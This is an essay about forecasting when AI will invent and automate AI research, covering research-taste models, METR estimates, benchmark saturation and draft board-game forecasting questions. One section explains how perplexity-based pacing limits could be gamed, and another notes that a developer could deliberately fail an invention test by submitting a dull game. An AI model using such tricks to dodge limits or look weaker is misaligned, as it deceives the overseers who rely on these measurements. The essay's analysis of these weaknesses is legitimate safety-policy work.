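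Kantrowitz objected that a system with all the abilities on Hassabis's list would already be superintelligent. Hassabis replied that Einstein and others invented new theories with ordinary human brains, so the standard is a human one. His dates therefore refer to a system that matches the best people in every field. Someone who uses "AGI" for a system that matches a typical professional could agree with him about the technology and still give a much earlier date.

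### Can AI transform research without inventing?

Many important problems are already well defined, so a system that only solves them could still change the world. Daniel Kokotajlo makes a similar argument in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). He takes seriously current AI's trouble learning continually and its need for huge amounts of data, but doubts that AI must overcome either weakness to automate most AI research. He expects AI to find the missing methods soon after it automates that research. The argument also works for invention, because much AI research pursues goals people have already set, such as making a model more accurate at the same cost.

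AI may already have sped up research a great deal, even though no one has shown that it can invent a game nearly as deep as Go. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. The estimate is rough, since METR would not be surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. AI could speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people still choose the directions.

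Another view is that invention will come from more search and better judgement, without any special ingredient. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is close to this view. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI methods use the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Hassabis thinks scaling up existing ideas could be enough, but leans toward the view that one or two more big breakthroughs will be needed.

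These views lead to different predictions about games. If invention comes from search and judgement, the best machine-made games should get steadily deeper as models improve and search longer. If it requires a breakthrough that nobody has made, the games should stop getting deeper, even as models become much better at solving problems they are given. Researchers could test this now by repeating the same game-inventing experiment with several generations of models.

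### Research taste in a forecasting model

The closest thing to invention in current forecasting models is **research taste**, the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The AI Futures Project's model uses it to predict how AI will automate AI research.

The model has three stages. The first predicts when AI will replace all of a leading developer's programmers. The second predicts when AI's research taste will match the best human researcher's, which would make human AI researchers unnecessary. Lifland and colleagues call such a system a superhuman AI researcher. The third stage predicts how fast AI can improve itself from there.

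Taste matters because it multiplies the value of every experiment:

research effort = research taste × number of experiments run in a given time

A developer whose taste doubles gets as much from 1,000 experiments as it used to get from 2,000. Taste matters more once programming is automated, because computing power then limits how many experiments the developer can run.

The model assumes that AI's taste rises smoothly with effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. It has no separate threshold for originality. But progress also gets harder as the easy ideas run out:

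growth rate of software efficiency = research effort / S^β

Here S is the software's current efficiency, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces half the growth rate once S has quadrupled.

After AI has taken over the research, the question is whether taste improves fast enough to keep progress from slowing down. The modelers define b so that, if only taste improves, each doubling of AI's contribution takes b times as long as the one before. With their median inputs b is 1.2, so progress from taste alone slows down. But b is below 1 in 38% of their simulations, which means progress speeds up, and below 0.7 in 17%. If the first doubling takes a year, five doublings take about seven and a half years when b is 1.2, but less than three years when b is 0.7.

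Three inputs determine b: how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median one, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. There is little data on them. The modelers estimated how quickly taste improves from how fast AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. That is a reasonable first estimate, but AI may improve more slowly at choosing experiments than at tasks with quick feedback. The AI Futures Project says that some of its inputs are intuitive guesses.

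After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
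| Extending developers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The full model gives the earliest date because it allows for further automation and because the simulations it keeps usually start with AI that has better taste in choosing experiments. In the median case, AI's taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. This estimate comes from the speed of progress, so testing taste directly would be a valuable check. If AI turned out to be much worse than a median researcher at choosing experiments, the February date would be hard to defend.

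Other inputs can matter more. The model originally predicted when AI would replace programmers from METR's **time horizon**, the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that one assumption about how this trend accelerates could move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model avoids the assumption and does not separate taste from programming. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) agree that the time horizon has huge weaknesses and add two other ways to predict the date.

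The forecasts have also moved quickly for reasons unrelated to invention. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that faster AI progress in programming moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI replacing programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, he thought there was a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, he and his colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many people remain skeptical.

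Research taste is also narrower than invention-level capability. A system could be excellent at choosing experiments that make language models more efficient, yet be unable to judge what makes a game worth playing. *Research is exploration* raises the question of how far taste carries over to new situations and how quickly it goes out of date as a field advances. A machine-made rival to Go would be weak evidence about AI research if taste doesn't carry over well, but if it carries over easily, games would be a convenient place to detect it.

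### Tests with fixed answers run out

Forecasters want to measure invention because ordinary tests stop being informative once AI can pass them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 later scored 86.4%. Understanding AI notes that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%.

FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, ran out of problems that AI couldn't solve much faster. The best score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated. Forecasters can no longer use it to distinguish a model that barely passes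 from one that is far better.

Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR might give up measuring time horizons by 2027, because building ever longer tasks and paying skilled people to attempt them gets expensive. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that the abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". A test of invention has no fixed set of right answers for an AI to exhaust, since there can always be a deeper game, but the difficulty is in judging the results.

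### The dispute over perplexity

Another way to avoid running out of questions is to measure how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, its log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over a long text, and a lower value means better prediction. A model that gives four tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 has a log-perplexity of about 0.95 on them. Researchers also call this number the pretraining loss, because they use it to measure pretraining, the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and follow instructions.

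On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and proposed that AI developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He also published Anthropic's figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

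One is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI models using Anthropic's score for overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behavior.

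His other objection, reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), is that loss is easy to game. A developer could avoid the limit by changing its training in ways that make the number worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns some tokens zero probability, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch anything so obvious and worry more about subtler tricks. They still support the proposal as one part of a larger system of limits.

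Even honestly reported scores can be hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total −ln p of 100. If one divides the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 160, their averages per token are 0.80 and 0.63. Larsen and colleagues think an outside group could fix this fairly easily with a shared set of test texts.

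Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading developers' models, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

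Invention is hard to forecast mainly because nobody knows what level of perplexity it requires. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which levels. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

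A test of invention would fill that gap, but it would make a very poor limit because a developer that wanted to fail could submit a dull game. Designing a deep game is hard, so a pass is much better evidence than a failure when the developer has a reason to look weak.

### How much should a pass count?

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system has invention-level capability, and the system then passes a test. How much the pass should raise this estimate depends on how often a system without that capability would also pass.

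If a capable system passes 80% of the time and an incapable one 40%, the new probability is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 / 0.48 = 33%

If an incapable system passes only 5% of the time, the new probability is 0.16/0.20, or 80%. Passing this harder test is therefore much stronger evidence than passing the easier one. If the system is trying to pass, a failure lowers the estimate to about 8% on the easier test and 5% on the harder one.

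The forecaster then has to turn a belief about invention into a belief about dates. The table uses made-up numbers for two forecasters who both move from 20% to 80% after an AI passes the harder test.

| Forecaster's view | Chance of the milestone by 2030 if AI can invent now | Chance if it can't | Forecast before the pass | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI requires invention | 60% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
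| Automated AI research mostly requires solving problems | 70% | 50% | 54% | 66% |

The forecaster who thinks AGI requires invention changes their forecast by 30 points and the other changes theirs by 12, and both are reasoning correctly. Someone who expects invention to improve gradually would also want to know how deep the game was, because a system that barely passes may be only slightly better than one that barely failed last year.

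### Two draft forecasting questions

A forecasting question needs exact wording, because small changes in it can move the answers by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for machines being able to do every job. It also cites a combined forecast from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold that gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030. None of these forecasts measures what people expect of machine invention in particular.

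A question about games could be much more specific. Here is one that a panel could settle fairly soon:

*By December 31, 2028, will a board game invented by AI pass a blind trial by expert players?*

- An AI system writes the complete rules in no more than 500 words, for two players and without luck or hidden information. Its developers publish all their prompts, and no person edits the rules.
- Each team enters one game a year and registers the rules before the trial begins.
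- A program trains itself on the game and on 9×9 Go with the same computing power. It must still be getting stronger at the new game when training ends.
- Nine strong players of different games, with no ties to AI developers, study the entry for three months. They also study two shallow games and two obscure deep ones, without knowing which is which. At least six must rank the entry above both shallow games.
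- Anyone who finds a simple winning strategy before the panel votes receives $20,000, and the game fails.

The number of votes matters a great deal. Suppose the judges decide independently, and each has an 80% chance of ranking a deep game above both shallow ones and a 50% chance of ranking a middling game above them. If an incapable system enters a middling game, the results are as follows.

| Votes needed | Deep game passes | Middling game passes | Belief after a pass, starting at 20% |
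|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 9 | 91% | 25% | 47% |
| 7 of 9 | 74% | 9% | 67% |
| 8 of 9 | 44% | 2% | 85% |

Six votes is therefore too few for a convincing pass, but requiring eight would reject more than half of the deep games. More judges would help, as long as they don't all share the same tastes. The wording "a board game invented by AI" is also a weakness, because it covers any team's game. If ten teams enter middling games, there is a 95% chance that at least one gets six votes. Forecasters who want to learn about a particular system should ask about that system alone.

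The trial can't show whether a game would reward ten years of study, so another question could ask about long-run use:

*In 2035, will at least 300 people each play 50 or more rated games of a board game that AI invented before 2029?*

- An independent club or website keeps the records and removes automated accounts.
- Players who work for the developer, or whom anyone pays to play, don't count.
- At least three people without ties to the developer have published guides to the game's strategy.
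- Three judges, named when the question opens, settle disputes about who wrote the rules.

This comes closer to measuring what Hassabis means by "worthy of study", but adoption depends heavily on publicity and luck. If a deep new game has a 5% chance of attracting this many players and a shallow one has a 1% chance, success would raise a 20% probability that the game is deep to 56%, while failure would lower it only to 19%. The result would also come eight years too late to inform decisions about automated research in 2027.

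Forecasters could make the earlier question more useful by also estimating the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by 2030, first if the game passes and then if no game does. The difference would show how much they think invention matters. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, asked for similar estimates. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records of prediction, estimated the effects of AI assuming it had reached certain results on tests of AI research. With a game, the forecasters would later find out whether the assumption came true.
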